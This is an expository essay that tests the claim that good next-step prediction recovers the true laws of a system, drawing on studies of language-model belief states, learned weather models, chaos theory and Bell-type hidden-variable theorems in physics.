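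In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied six openly available language models, the largest with 9 billion parameters, instead of specially trained networks. They gave each model a prompt of 20,000 tokens from a hidden Markov model that was unlikely to have been in its training data. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 tokens and then levelled off. After that, linear probes recovered the belief states with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99 across 40 hidden Markov models.

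Balcells and colleagues also replaced the part of the activations that represented the current belief with one that represented a different belief. Doing this in the last third of the layers shifted the model's predictions towards those that the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief didn't have this effect. This is stronger evidence than a probe alone, because it shows that the representation affects the model's predictions.

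Some caution is still necessary, because Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models already predicted well. They also point out that every belief state contains the next-token probabilities, and that these alone might account for the whole effect. And the models predicted less well than the probes suggest. In a typical case, the best-studied model did about as well as an ideal predictor that used only the last three to five tokens.

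### Networks with physics built in

Programs can recover Newton's law of gravity from orbits when their designers supply enough of the physics. Vafa and colleagues cite 2023 work by Lemos and colleagues that did this with a graph neural network, which represents bodies as points and their interactions as links. The researchers had built in Newton's laws of motion, which relate force to acceleration, so the network only had to learn how the force of gravity depends on the masses and the distance.

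Liu and colleagues group this system with earlier programs known as AI physicists, including one that Wu and Tegmark presented in 2019. These programs typically search for laws with a particular structure, such as a small number of terms, a symmetry or interactions between pairs of bodies.

Their success rules out one explanation for the failures, that orbits contain too little information to identify the law. As with the lamp, the data can be enough once the learner has a short list of candidates. But the designers of these systems supplied the list, so the results don't show that predictive loss would have led a general-purpose network to the same law.

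### From small models to large ones

If fine-tuning is a fair test, the orbit transformer is a counterexample to the claim that accurate prediction guarantees a mechanism that a network can apply to new tasks. One small network is enough to refute that claim, but it is much weaker evidence about what a large language model has learned, because its training data were so uniform. It was trained on 10 million sets of perfect ellipses, which geometry can describe as well as forces can. Large language models are trained on text about tides, comets, falling objects and spacecraft. One law of gravity helps to explain all of these, so representing that law would be more useful to a large model.

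A model can also learn the law directly from text. One trained on physics textbooks can complete a statement of the inverse-square law without having inferred anything from trajectories, so its ability to state the law is poor evidence that it uses the law to predict them.

Vafa and colleagues tested this with three reasoning models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet orbiting a star, along with ten values of the force's strength, and asked for the remaining values. Most of the answers were poor. Newton's law almost certainly appeared many times in the models' training data, but the researchers did not tell them that the values were forces. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models may do better.

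Even a perfect score, however, would be unclear evidence about what minimising predictive loss can achieve, because reasoning models are also trained for a different objective. After training them on text, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates whole answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Suppose that 60 per cent of the solutions to a physics problem in the training text are correct and the rest make the same mistake. Log loss is lowest when the model gives the correct solution a probability of 0.6, but if only correct solutions earn a reward, the expected reward is highest when that probability is 1.

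A reasoning model that applied Newton's law successfully might therefore have learned to do so by being rewarded for correct calculations. A failure would be ambiguous too, since reinforcement learning can change what a model does with knowledge it gained from text. To separate the two influences, researchers could set the same problems to a base model and to the version its developer trained further. The later training would account for any difference between their scores, and only the base model's score would bear directly on janus's argument.

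## Why simulations depart from reality

During training, a predictor is always given the actual past. In a rollout it predicts from a past it generated itself, so an error at one step becomes part of the input to the next. Janus held that a wrong theory still produces simulations, but that these systematically diverge from reality. This is true of many wrong theories but not all, and in a chaotic system even the right theory's simulations soon stop matching what actually happens.

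### From one step to a whole trajectory

For a model that predicts probabilities, the loss on single steps tells us directly how far whole rollouts differ from reality. Let P be the true probability of a trajectory x₁, …, x_T and Q the probability that the model gives it. Both are products of one-step probabilities, so the logarithm of P/Q is a sum with one term per step. Averaging over real trajectories gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

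D(P‖Q) = Σₜ E[D(p(·|x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ‖ q(·|x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))],

where E means the average over real pasts. The right-hand side is the total excess loss that the model suffers when it predicts real trajectories one step at a time, which is what training reduces. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, derive the same result for text: the next-token loss multiplied by the length of a document equals the entropy of whole documents plus the divergence between real and generated ones.

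An excess of 0.001 bits per step therefore adds up to 1 bit over 1,000 steps. Pinsker's inequality, which earlier limited the error in a single prediction, also applies to the total. After 100 steps, the model's probability for any event in the trajectory is wrong by at most 0.19. The limit rises to 0.59 after 1,000 steps and exceeds one after 10,000, where it no longer constrains the error.

The chain rule also applies to ryan_greenblatt's example of a model that gives an impossible token a 1 per cent chance at every step. Its excess loss over 1,000 tokens is 14.5 bits, and a rollout of that length has a 2⁻¹⁴·⁵ chance of avoiding the token throughout. The sum ignores what the model does after such a token, but this matters little while the total is small, since few rollouts then contain one.

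Point forecasts trained on squared error have no comparable guarantee. Suppose a network's prediction is off by 0.001 at every step, always in the same direction, and that the system multiplies any error already present by a. After T steps the error is

0.001 × (1 + a + a² + … + aᵀ⁻¹).

After 100 steps, the accumulated error is 0.01 if a is 0.9, 0.1 if a is 1, and 138 if a is 1.1. The squared error on single steps is one millionth in all three cases, so it can't be used to predict which will happen.

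We could turn the point forecast into probabilities by centring a bell curve of width σ on it. If real outcomes scatter by the same σ, an error of δ adds δ²/(2σ²) nats to the expected loss at each step. With δ = 0.001 and σ = 0.1, that is only 0.00007 bits. The chain rule's bound then applies to rollouts that draw their next state from the bell curve, even when a is 1.1, because real trajectories spread apart as fast as simulated ones. But the excess loss grows without limit as the real scatter shrinks, so the bound is not useful for a deterministic system. It also doesn't apply to a rollout that always takes the centre of the curve. The orbit network made point forecasts of this kind, and its simulated planets fell into the star until Liu and colleagues trained it on noisy pasts.

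### A guarantee for stretches of text

The limit from the chain rule gets weaker as a document gets longer. Cao and Vempala prove a guarantee that doesn't depend on the document's length. They consider a test that takes the opening of a real document, followed by k tokens from either the document or the model, and outputs 0 or 1. The test's advantage is the difference between how often it outputs 1 for the model's tokens and for the real ones, averaged over all positions in the document.

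The theorem concerns recurrent neural networks, which read a text one token at a time and carry forward a memory of fixed size. The tests are also recurrent networks, with limits on their size and running time. For any such limits, window k and tolerance ε, minimising the next-token loss over networks of a suitable size produces a model against which no such test has an advantage above ε. The network size needed grows only polynomially with k, 1/ε and the size of the tests.

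The proof uses a successful test to build a better model. If a test has advantage α, we can multiply the model's probability for a block of k tokens by e^(−α) whenever the test outputs 1, then rescale. Doing this throughout a document lowers the loss by at least α²/(4k) nats per token. A somewhat larger network can make this correction by including a copy of the test. So if no somewhat larger network has a loss lower by at least ε²/(4k), no test has an advantage above ε. The developer doesn't need to know what the tests are for this to hold.

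For k = 100 and ε = 0.1, the threshold is 0.000025 nats per token. The loss can't fall below zero, so it can drop by that much only a limited number of times as the network grows. Cao and Vempala choose the starting size at random from a list ten times longer than this limit, so the chosen size is suitable with a probability of at least 0.9.

This partly answers the objection about the impossible token. A test that looks for the token in a window of 100 tokens would find it 63 per cent of the time, so a model covered by the theorem could not keep producing it. But the theorem covers only models with the lowest loss available at their size, and Cao and Vempala leave open how much text a developer would need to find such a model.

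Each test also starts from real text and examines at most k generated tokens, so when k is 100, the theorem doesn't cover the last page of a 10,000-token rollout. A model may also have flaws that only a larger test could detect. The biggest drawback is the model's running time, which can grow exponentially with the window. Cao and Vempala think this is unavoidable for some texts. For example, in the earlier list of products and their prime factors, a small network could check a line by multiplying, but finding the factors of a large enough product is believed to be infeasible.

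### Wrong laws that drift and wrong laws that don't

A clock is a simple example of systematic divergence. Suppose its hand turns once every 100 steps, or 3.6 degrees a step, and a model's period is about 1 per cent too long, so its hand falls behind by 0.036 degrees a step. After 50 turns the model is half a turn behind. After 100 turns the two hands briefly line up again, so the gap at any one moment is a poor measure of how wrong the model's law is.

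Suppose the real hand also wanders at random by about 1 degree a step. The model's excess loss is only 0.0009 bits a step. After ten turns the model lags by 36 degrees on average, while the wandering has moved the real hand by a typical 32 degrees. After 50 turns the average lag is 180 degrees and the typical wandering is 71. The lag grows in proportion to time, but the wandering grows only with the square root of time, so the error in the model's law eventually matters much more than the random wandering.

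With a cooling cup of coffee, by contrast, a simulation's error eventually shrinks even if its law is wrong. Suppose the coffee starts at 80°C in a room at 20°C, and its excess over room temperature shrinks by a factor of e every 30 minutes. A model in which the coffee cools 5 per cent too fast will be wrong by about 1.1 degrees after half an hour, but by less than a tenth of a degree after two and a half hours, because both the real and the simulated coffee are approaching room temperature.

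A wrong law can also be accurate because we never use it where it fails. For example, a simulation of the earlier planets at radius 1 would stay correct forever with a force that grew with distance, although the same force would fail at radius 4. Newton's law of gravity is slightly wrong everywhere, but its error in the rotation of Mercury's orbit is only 43 arcseconds a century, so a simulated orbit would take about 8,400 years to be off by one degree.

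So janus's claim holds only if the simulation enters situations in which the law is wrong and the system does not wipe out the resulting errors.

### When the right law loses the path

In a chaotic system, small differences between two states grow exponentially on average, even if both states follow exactly the same law. A standard example is the set of three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a simplified model of convection:

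dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z.

If a simulation starts with a small error e₀, the error after time t is about e₀e^(λt), where λ is the leading Lyapunov exponent, the average growth rate of small errors. The forecast is useful until the error reaches some tolerance Δ, which happens at the forecast horizon

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/e₀).

Making the initial state 1,000 times more accurate adds (ln 1,000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ, to the horizon. Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024), in *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, give λ as about 0.9 for Lorenz's equations, so the horizon grows by about 7.7 of the equations' time units. A further thousandfold improvement adds only another 7.7. In a system where errors double every day, each such improvement adds about ten days.

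Errors in the law grow in the same way. If a wrong law adds new error at a steady rate s, the total is roughly

e(t) = e₀e^(λt) + (s/λ)(e^(λt) − 1).

After a while, the error in the law has the same effect as an extra initial error of s/λ. The formula also shows why a simulation's departure from the real path is poor evidence against its law. When s = 0 the law is perfect, but the first term still grows from the initial error until the simulation is useless as a forecast. Any computer that rounds its numbers has such an initial error.

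### Matching the long-run statistics

A simulation that has diverged from the system's actual trajectory may still reproduce its general behaviour. Nobody can forecast whether it will rain in London on a given day next year, but a good climate model can estimate how often it rains there in that month. Comparing long-run statistics is therefore a fairer test of a chaotic system's model than comparing trajectories day by day.

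Low one-step error doesn't guarantee that a model will reproduce a system's long-run statistics. Park and colleagues trained several types of neural network on 10,000 points from a trajectory of Lorenz's equations, using squared error. One of them predicted the system's rate of change at 8,000 new points with an average error below 5 per cent. But in a long rollout, it followed a path quite unlike almost any path of the real system, and the proportion of time it spent in different regions was wrong.

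They then also trained networks on the Jacobian, a table of how much a slight change in each part of the current state would change each part of the next. In the results below, the first measure is how far the states in a long rollout would have to move, on average, to have the same distribution as the real ones. The second is the combined error in all three Lyapunov exponents.

| Network | Training | Distance from the true distribution | Error in the exponents |
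|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Squared error | 18.97 | 9.70 |
| Fully connected | With Jacobian | 0.68 | 0.012 |
| Residual | Squared error | 1.36 | 10.85 |
| Residual | With Jacobian | 0.14 | 0.011 |
| Fourier | Squared error | 10.54 | 22.16 |
| Fourier | With Jacobian | 1.31 | 0.051 |

Park and colleagues plotted the exponents of one network trained only on squared error. Its leading exponent was about right, so it would have given a reasonable estimate of the forecast horizon. Its most negative exponent was wrong. In the real system this exponent is about −14.5, and it measures how quickly a state that has strayed from the usual region returns to it. A rollout strays constantly because of its own errors, so this exponent matters much more in simulation than in one-step prediction. Adding training data from outside the usual region did not solve the problem.

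For this remedy, however, Park and colleagues computed the Jacobian from Lorenz's equations, so the better networks were trained with information about the law that an observer with a single recorded trajectory lacks. Recordings of many trajectories from nearly identical starting points would contain the same information, because they would show how small differences grow or shrink.

Park and colleagues also use a result called shadowing, which applies to an idealised class of chaotic systems. If a model's predictions and Jacobian are both close enough to those of the true law, then every real trajectory has a model trajectory that stays near it for ever, though the model's has to start from a slightly different state. A wrong law can therefore follow the real path if someone adjusts its starting state, and weather researchers have recently done something very similar.

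### Weather models without the butterfly effect

Learned weather models are probably the most successful simulators trained on records of a physical system. Networks such as GraphCast and Pangu-Weather learn from about 40 years of past weather to predict the state of the global atmosphere a few hours or a day ahead, and forecasters feed each prediction back in to forecast further ahead. According to *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026), these networks beat the best conventional models on many common measures of skill.

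The atmosphere is chaotic in a stronger sense than Lorenz's three equations. Small features such as thunderstorms change much faster than large ones such as depressions, so errors in small features grow faster. Suppose an error takes four days to spread from the second-largest features to the largest, and each earlier stage takes half as long as the one after it. The total can't exceed 4 + 2 + 1 + … = 8 days, however small the first error was. Researchers call this the butterfly effect, a narrower use of the term than the popular one. Each halving of the initial error extends the forecast by less than the one before, up to a fixed limit, whereas in ordinary chaos each halving adds the same amount of time.

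Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, tested Pangu-Weather by starting forecasts from slightly different states and then shrinking the differences. The differences grew at about the same rate whatever their size, whereas in a conventional model the smallest grow fastest. If the real atmosphere behaved as Pangu-Weather does, we could forecast the weather as far ahead as we liked by measuring it precisely enough. Growth was mostly realistic when the initial differences were as large as the uncertainty in today's measurements, so Pangu-Weather is another model that works well in the conditions where people use it despite having learned a wrong law.

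Several networks share this problem. Selz and Craig (2026) tested a number of AI models in *Can AI‐based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?* and found that none reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. In some, small disturbances did grow rapidly at first, but only because of numerical noise. Selz and Craig explain that in conventional models, tiny disturbances grow first where air rises and its moisture condenses, then spread to larger features, and affect even the largest after about two weeks.

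Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the missing butterfly effect to the training data, which leave out small features and rapid changes. They tested this on another system devised by Lorenz, in which eight slow variables represent large-scale weather and 256 fast ones represent smaller features. They trained twelve networks with the same design and loss, but varied which variables the data included and how often they were recorded. Networks trained only on occasional values of the slow variables forecast well but had no butterfly effect. Networks trained on the full data behaved much more like the real system, with tiny errors growing rapidly, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

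They found a similar pattern in Pangu-Weather, which consists of four separate networks with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Forecasters normally combine them to take as few steps as possible, but Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each one alone. Forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days with the 24-hour network and only 2.0 days with the one-hour network, but tiny errors grew in the one-hour network much as they do in a conventional model.

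Part of that loss of skill probably comes from compounding errors, because the one-hour network feeds its output back into itself 24 times as often. The one-hour network also generated small-scale variations that were barely present in the training data, which Hassanzadeh and colleagues regard as a warning sign. The experiments on Lorenz's system are more convincing. Networks given only the slow variables lacked the butterfly effect even when they took the shortest steps, so short steps alone don't produce it.

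Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained networks to predict the previous day's weather from the current day's. The networks' predictions were useful up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for the matching forecast network. This is practically impossible with a conventional model. Friction and mixing smooth out differences, as when milk spreads through coffee, so running the equations backwards makes even tiny errors grow very rapidly. The networks must have learned a smoother and more nearly reversible law than the one the atmosphere follows.

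This complicates janus's equivalence, because the networks that forecast better behaved less like the real physics, but it doesn't contradict the theorem about log loss. A record that omits thunderstorms has its own best predictor, which averages over the thunderstorms that could have occurred, just as a text predictor averages over possible authors. A perfect predictor could never do worse with extra data, since it could ignore it. The networks that saw everything forecast worse because they had learned the fast variables imperfectly and then fed their errors into later predictions. A law of the coarse record can therefore be more useful to a learner with limited ability.

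### Adjusting the start to fit the outcome

According to *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025), the belief that detailed forecasts can't extend much beyond two weeks goes back to a 1966 report that errors in an early atmospheric model doubled every five days. Vonich and Hakim tried to show that the real limit is longer by searching for starting states from which GraphCast would follow the actual weather for a month.

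Because GraphCast is a neural network, a program can calculate how any change to its input would affect its forecast error many days later. For each of 732 times in 2020, Vonich and Hakim ran GraphCast forward from the best estimate of the atmosphere's state. They compared the forecast with what had happened, adjusted the starting state to reduce the error, and repeated this many times while gradually lengthening the forecast.

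The adjusted starting states reduced the error at ten days by 86 per cent on average, and by at least 77 per cent in every case. In a smaller set of 61 starting states, adjusted over 32 days, forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns remained useful for 27.5 days and kept some skill for 33 days. Vonich and Hakim argue that if errors in small features ruined large-scale forecasts within two weeks, no starting state could have kept forecasts useful for this long. They suggest that small features may affect large ones only weakly, in which case the missing butterfly effect would be at most a minor defect.

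There is some evidence that the adjustments corrected real errors. On average, they strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Weather balloon measurements independently suggest that the standard estimates make part of this circulation too weak. But applying this average correction alone lowered GraphCast's loss by only 1 to 2 per cent.

The search also used the weather being forecast. Small differences in the starting conditions double about once a day in GraphCast, so they grow about 16,000-fold in two weeks. Starting conditions chosen with hindsight may therefore offset GraphCast's mistakes or the effects of disturbances that nobody could have foreseen. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted conditions to Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast. Pangu-Weather couldn't use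 all the adjusted information, which accounts for some of the difference, but they accept that the adjustments were partly specific to GraphCast.

Their next study makes the original interpretation harder to defend, because the same forecast error could be attributed to either the initial conditions or the law the model had learned. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) kept the initial conditions fixed and adjusted GraphCast's parameters separately for each of 36 forecasts. This reduced the loss over ten days by 76 per cent, compared with 79 per cent when they adjusted only the initial conditions and 80 per cent when they adjusted both.

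Adjusting the law by changing just 1,536 numbers, equal to about 0.004 per cent of GraphCast's parameter count, removed 71 per cent of the error at ten days but made the forecast slightly worse at six hours. A correction to the physics should help from the beginning, so this looks more like steering the forecast towards a known outcome.

Vonich and Hakim then used Pangu-Weather to check changes to the starting state. They accepted a change only if it improved the forecasts of both models, and otherwise allowed only GraphCast's parameters to change. The table gives the average reduction in the error of one pressure measure over ten days.

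| Change applied | Without the referee | With the referee |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted start, in GraphCast | 79% | 31% |
| Adjusted start, in Pangu-Weather | 14% | 21% |
| Adjusted start and parameters, in GraphCast | not applicable | 75% |

With the referee, the adjusted start helped GraphCast much less than before and Pangu-Weather somewhat more, as we would expect if it now contained fewer corrections for GraphCast's own faults. But the accompanying parameter changes, used without the adjusted start, improved forecasts by 7 per cent on the first day and made them 9 per cent worse by the fifth, so they were not a general fix. A wrong start could also suit both models if they shared faults. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less sure that their 30-day forecasts were evidence of a longer limit, because they can't distinguish real correction from overfitting.

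### Wrong law, wrong start or chance

The most direct way to test a law is to restart it from an observed state at every step, so that errors can't build up. In the clock example, random movements of about 1 degree hide the law's error of 0.036 degrees on any single step. Averaging over many steps shrinks the random part but leaves the law's error, so after about 3,100 steps, or 31 turns, the average error should be about twice its standard error. Sorting the errors by situation also helps, because a law that predicts too much movement in some situations and too little in others could have an average error of zero.

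A second test is to improve the starting measurements. In the formula for e(t), a more accurate start shrinks the first term and leaves the second unchanged. If better measurements stop improving the forecast, the remaining error must come from the law or from chance. The test is hard to apply to the weather because nobody observes the complete starting state. Forecasters estimate it by combining observations with a model, and where observations are sparse, the model's errors get into the estimate.

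Meteorologists therefore also run one centre's model from another centre's starting state. An error that recurs when a different model runs from the same starting state probably comes from that state, while one that persists when the same model runs from a different state probably comes from the model. Vonich and Hakim report that such experiments have generally linked errors that vary from case to case with the starting state, and persistent biases with the model.

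To tell whether a system's behaviour involves chance, we would ideally return it to exactly the same state many times and see whether the outcomes differed. A physicist can come close to this in a laboratory, but the atmosphere never repeats itself. We can instead check a model's probabilities against how often things happen. If it rains on 30 per cent of the days for which a model gives a 30 per cent chance of rain, the model's uncertainty is about right for the information it uses. A forecaster who knew only how often it rains locally would pass the same test by giving every day that same chance of rain, although a satellite picture would show that many of those days were almost certain to be dry.

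## Chance, hidden variables and what physics leaves unpredictable

Janus claims that chance in the laws is equivalent to unknowable hidden variables. This is true with respect to predictive loss, and a simple construction converts either description into the other.

### Rewriting chance as a hidden number

The particle that goes left with probability 0.7 could be following a deterministic rule. Suppose each release comes with a hidden number u, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the particle goes left if u is below 0.7 and right otherwise. An observer who can't see u still sees the particle go left 70 per cent of the time, so the lowest possible loss for that observer is still 0.881 bits per release, though it would be zero for one who could see u.

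The same construction works for any probabilistic rule. We divide the interval from 0 to 1 into one stretch per outcome, each as long as that outcome's probability, and choose the outcome whose stretch contains u. Programs that generate text from a language model do much the same. A random-number generator supplies u, and anyone who knows the generator's starting value can reproduce the whole text.

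The construction moves all the probability out of the law and into the starting conditions, where we still have to assume that the values of u are evenly spread and independent.

The philosopher Charlotte Werndl (2009) shows in *Are Deterministic Descriptions And Indeterministic Descriptions Observationally Equivalent?* that every random process has a deterministic counterpart that gives the same predictions. In her general construction, the hidden state is the entire sequence of outcomes, past and future. The sequence shifts by one place at each step, and the observer sees only the outcome at a fixed position. Werndl calls this a cheat, because the state already contains all the outcomes.

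Her other examples don't have this fault. In the baker's system, the state is a point in a square with sides of length 1. Each step stretches the square to twice its width and half its height, cuts it down the middle and puts the right half on top of the left, as a baker might fold dough. Each step therefore doubles the point's horizontal position x, then subtracts 1 if the result is above 1. If x starts at 0.37, its next values are 0.74, 0.48, 0.96, 0.92 and 0.84. An observer who sees only which half of the square the point is in records left, right, left, right, right, right.

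If the starting point is chosen at random, this record has exactly the same probabilities as a series of fair coin tosses. The first binary digit of x is 0 in the left half and 1 in the right half, and doubling x moves its digits up one place. The observer is therefore reading the binary digits of the starting point one at a time, and the digits of a random number are independent.

An observer who sees only the halves has a loss of one bit at every step, however long the record. Somebody who measured x at the start to ten binary digits, about one part in a thousand, could predict the first ten halves with no loss. The position is hidden from the first observer but could be known, so this loss isn't the irreducible kind that janus describes.

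Some uncertainty remains even with better instruments. Suppose an observer divides the square into a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 cells and sees which cell the point occupies at each step. The current cell determines the next nine halves, but it leaves two equally likely options for the next cell, which depends on an eleventh digit that the observer hasn't seen. The best prediction of the next cell therefore has a loss of one bit per step, and a finer grid gives the same result.

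Werndl proves that for many deterministic systems, and for any accuracy short of perfection, some random process gives the same predictions to within that accuracy. These systems include Lorenz's equations and some models of colliding hard balls, if we observe them only at regular intervals. In the matching process, the probabilities of the next state depend on the current state. Independent coin tosses can't match such a system at every level of accuracy, because the system's current state limits where it can go next.

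Some of the randomness an observer finds would disappear with more observation. Suppose a clock hand turns by the same irrational fraction of a circle at each step, and she sees only which half of the dial it is in. The current half doesn't determine the next, so the observations look random when considered one at a time. But as the record grew, it would reveal the hand's angle more precisely, and the loss of a predictor that used the whole record would fall towards zero.

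If a deterministic and a random description fit equally well, it's not obvious which to prefer. Some philosophers have favoured the deterministic one, because greater accuracy may force us to replace the random one. Werndl replies that the random description would still be right if the phenomenon involved chance on a scale too small to see. In *On the Observational Equivalence of Continuous-Time Deterministic and Indeterministic Descriptions* (2011), she adds that we can't decide by comparing probabilities, because both descriptions give the same ones. But *Determinism and Indeterminism as Model Artefacts* (2025) notes that she later allowed for indirect evidence, such as support from a wider theory. The obvious candidate is quantum mechanics, which gives only probabilities for the outcomes of many measurements.

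### Hidden variables that the data can rule out

In 1964 the physicist John Bell proved that one natural kind of hidden variable can't reproduce all the predictions of quantum theory. Suppose a source sends one particle to Alice and another to Bob, who is far away. Each of them chooses between two measurements, and every measurement gives +1 or −1. The particles may carry any amount of hidden information from the source.

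Bell's theorem assumes locality and free choice. Locality means that Alice's outcome depends only on the hidden information and her own choice of measurement, and likewise for Bob. Free choice means that their choices are statistically independent of the hidden information.

Let a₀ and a₁ be the outcomes of Alice's two measurements and b₀ and b₁ the outcomes of Bob's. The Clauser–Horne–Shimony–Holt (CHSH) value combines the averages of their products:

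S = ⟨a₀b₀⟩ + ⟨a₀b₁⟩ + ⟨a₁b₀⟩ − ⟨a₁b₁⟩.

If the hidden information fixes all four outcomes, then for each pair of particles the combination equals a₀(b₀ + b₁) + a₁(b₀ − b₁). Since b₀ and b₁ are each +1 or −1, one of the brackets is zero and the other is 2 or −2. The combination is always 2 or −2, so its average can't be above 2. If the hidden information gives only probabilities for each side, we can rewrite that chance as another hidden number on each side, as we did for the particle, and the same limit applies.

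In quantum theory, S can be as high as 2√2, or about 2.83. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (Del Santo and Gisin, 2026) gives a set of measurements that reach this maximum. Their first three averages are 1/√2 and the last is −1/√2.

This difference affects the loss. With these measurements, the product of the two outcomes has the sign that raises S in 85.4 per cent of cases, while a local hidden-variable model can reach at most 75 per cent. If Alice and Bob use all four combinations of measurements equally often, any such model has an excess loss of at least 0.046 bits per pair, whatever its hidden information. Loss can therefore rule out local hidden variables, although it can't distinguish chance from hidden variables in general.

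Experiments agree with quantum theory. According to *Tackling Loopholes in Experimental Tests of Bell's Inequality* (2020), Stuart Freedman and John Clauser's result from the 1970s was equivalent to S = 2.388 ± 0.072, more than five standard deviations above the limit. But sceptics could object that the detectors in early tests missed most of the particles, or that a signal might have had time to pass between the two sides.

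*Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins* (2015) reports a test without these weaknesses, on electrons in diamonds 1.3 kilometres apart. In 245 trials, S was 2.42 ± 0.20. The probability of a violation at least this large under a local model is at most 0.039, so this result was fairly weak evidence on its own. Hensen, Kalb and colleagues repeated the test in *Loophole-free Bell test using electron spins in diamond* (2016) and obtained 2.35 ± 0.18, for a combined value of 2.38 ± 0.14. Several other groups have published loophole-free tests, and Del Santo and Gisin consider local hidden variables ruled out beyond reasonable doubt.

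That conclusion still depends on free choice. If some event in the distant past had determined both the hidden information and the experimenters' choices, a local theory could produce any correlations. Del Santo and Gisin report that the theorem holds unless the choices depend completely on the hidden information.

### Hidden positions that nobody can use

Bell's theorem allows hidden variables that aren't local. The best-known example is Bohmian mechanics, which David Bohm published in 1952, developing an idea from Louis de Broglie in the 1920s. In this theory, every particle has an exact position at all times, and these positions are the hidden variables. The wave function, which quantum theory uses to calculate probabilities, also guides the particles' motion. The motion is deterministic, but a particle's velocity can depend on the present position of another particle far away.

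Bohm's theory makes the same predictions as quantum theory for every experiment if the particles' positions start out with the distribution that quantum theory prescribes. Someone who knew the positions more precisely than that could make better predictions. Dürr, Goldstein and Zanghí (1992), in *Quantum Equilibrium and the Origin of Absolute Uncertainty*, argue that the theory itself makes such knowledge impossible.

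They start from the fact that knowledge of a particle's position must be physically stored outside the particle, for example in an instrument, a printout or a brain. The state of that object must then be correlated with the position. But in a Bohmian universe, given the particle's wave function, its position is statistically independent of the arrangement of everything around it. So even a complete description of the surroundings would not bring the loss below the quantum value.

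An observer can measure a particle's position to within a millimetre. But the measurement also leaves the particle with a new wave function confined to about that millimetre, so the observer again knows only what the wave function implies. A narrow wave function soon spreads, and the position becomes uncertain again. Dürr and colleagues point out that the observer can work out where the particle was before the measurement more precisely than the old wave function allowed, but by then it is too late to use this knowledge for the prediction.

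Their result applies to typical initial arrangements of the universe, and their analysis doesn't cover relativity. Within these limits, Bohmian mechanics is the case that janus describes. A physicist who believes in chance and one who believes in Bohm's hidden positions will make the same predictions and so have the same loss. This depends on the hidden positions being "unknowable". The position in the baker's system was also hidden, but no law prevented anyone from measuring it.

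### Could any extra information help?

Even if Bohm's hidden positions are useless for prediction, physicists might discover other information that helps at least a little. Suppose quantum theory gives a particle equal chances of +1 and −1, but the particle also carries a hidden bit Z. If Z is 0, the chance of +1 is 3/4, and if Z is 1, it is 1/4. When both values of Z are equally common, an observer who can't see Z finds equal chances and has an expected loss of one bit, while an observer who sees Z has an expected loss of 0.811 bits. Colbeck and Renner (2012), in *The completeness of quantum theory for predicting measurement outcomes*, use a hidden parameter of this kind to illustrate what a better theory might look like.

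Colbeck and Renner (2010) had already argued, in *No extension of quantum theory can have improved predictive power*, that no such theory is possible. They assume that quantum theory is correct and that experimenters can choose their measurements freely. A choice is free, in their sense, if it is uncorrelated with everything outside its future light cone, the region a signal from the choice could reach without travelling faster than light. It follows that the hidden information can't depend on which measurement somebody makes far away.

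The core of the proof extends Bell's set-up from two measurements on each side to N. The 2N measurements are equally spaced and numbered from 0 to 2N − 1, so that the next in the series would be measurement 0 with the outcomes +1 and −1 swapped. The particles come in pairs that always give the same outcome for the same measurement. For each pair, Alice makes one of the even-numbered measurements on one particle, and Bob makes one of the odd-numbered measurements on the other.

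Suppose that, given Z, measurement 0 gives +1 with probability 3/4. The probabilities of +1 for neighbouring measurements can't differ by more than the probability that their outcomes disagree, so the probability of +1 changes only a little at each step along the series. But the series ends with measurement 0 reversed, which gives +1 with probability 1/4. The probabilities of disagreement along the way must therefore add up to at least 1/2.

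*On the Colbeck–Renner Theorem* (Landsman, 2015) gives the quantum prediction for the sum as 2N sin²(π/4N). For N = 3 this is 0.40, which is too small to allow the hidden bit in our example. As N increases, the sum approaches zero, and any useful hidden information becomes impossible. We can convert the sum into a lower limit on the loss, because a forecast of p for one of two outcomes has an entropy of at least 1 − |2p − 1| bits.

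| Measurements on each side (N) | Sum of the disagreements | Highest average chance of a correct guess | Lowest possible loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.586 | 79.3% | 0.414 |
| 3 | 0.402 | 70.1% | 0.598 |
| 10 | 0.123 | 56.2% | 0.877 |
| 100 | 0.012 | 50.6% | 0.988 |

Real equipment can't approach the full bit so closely, because each additional measurement adds error. If 2 per cent of the pairs behave like unrelated coin tosses, Colbeck and Renner find that N = 8 gives the strongest result, and the limit is then about 0.69 bits. For N = 2 the sum equals 2 − S/2. If we take the combined value of S = 2.38 for the electrons in diamond at face value, no information compatible with free choice could have brought the loss below about 0.19 bits per outcome.

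To cover outcomes with unequal probabilities, Colbeck and Renner add a second measurement that divides each outcome into equally likely parts. They then treat the particle and the measuring device as an entangled pair, which reduces the problem to the case of equal probabilities.

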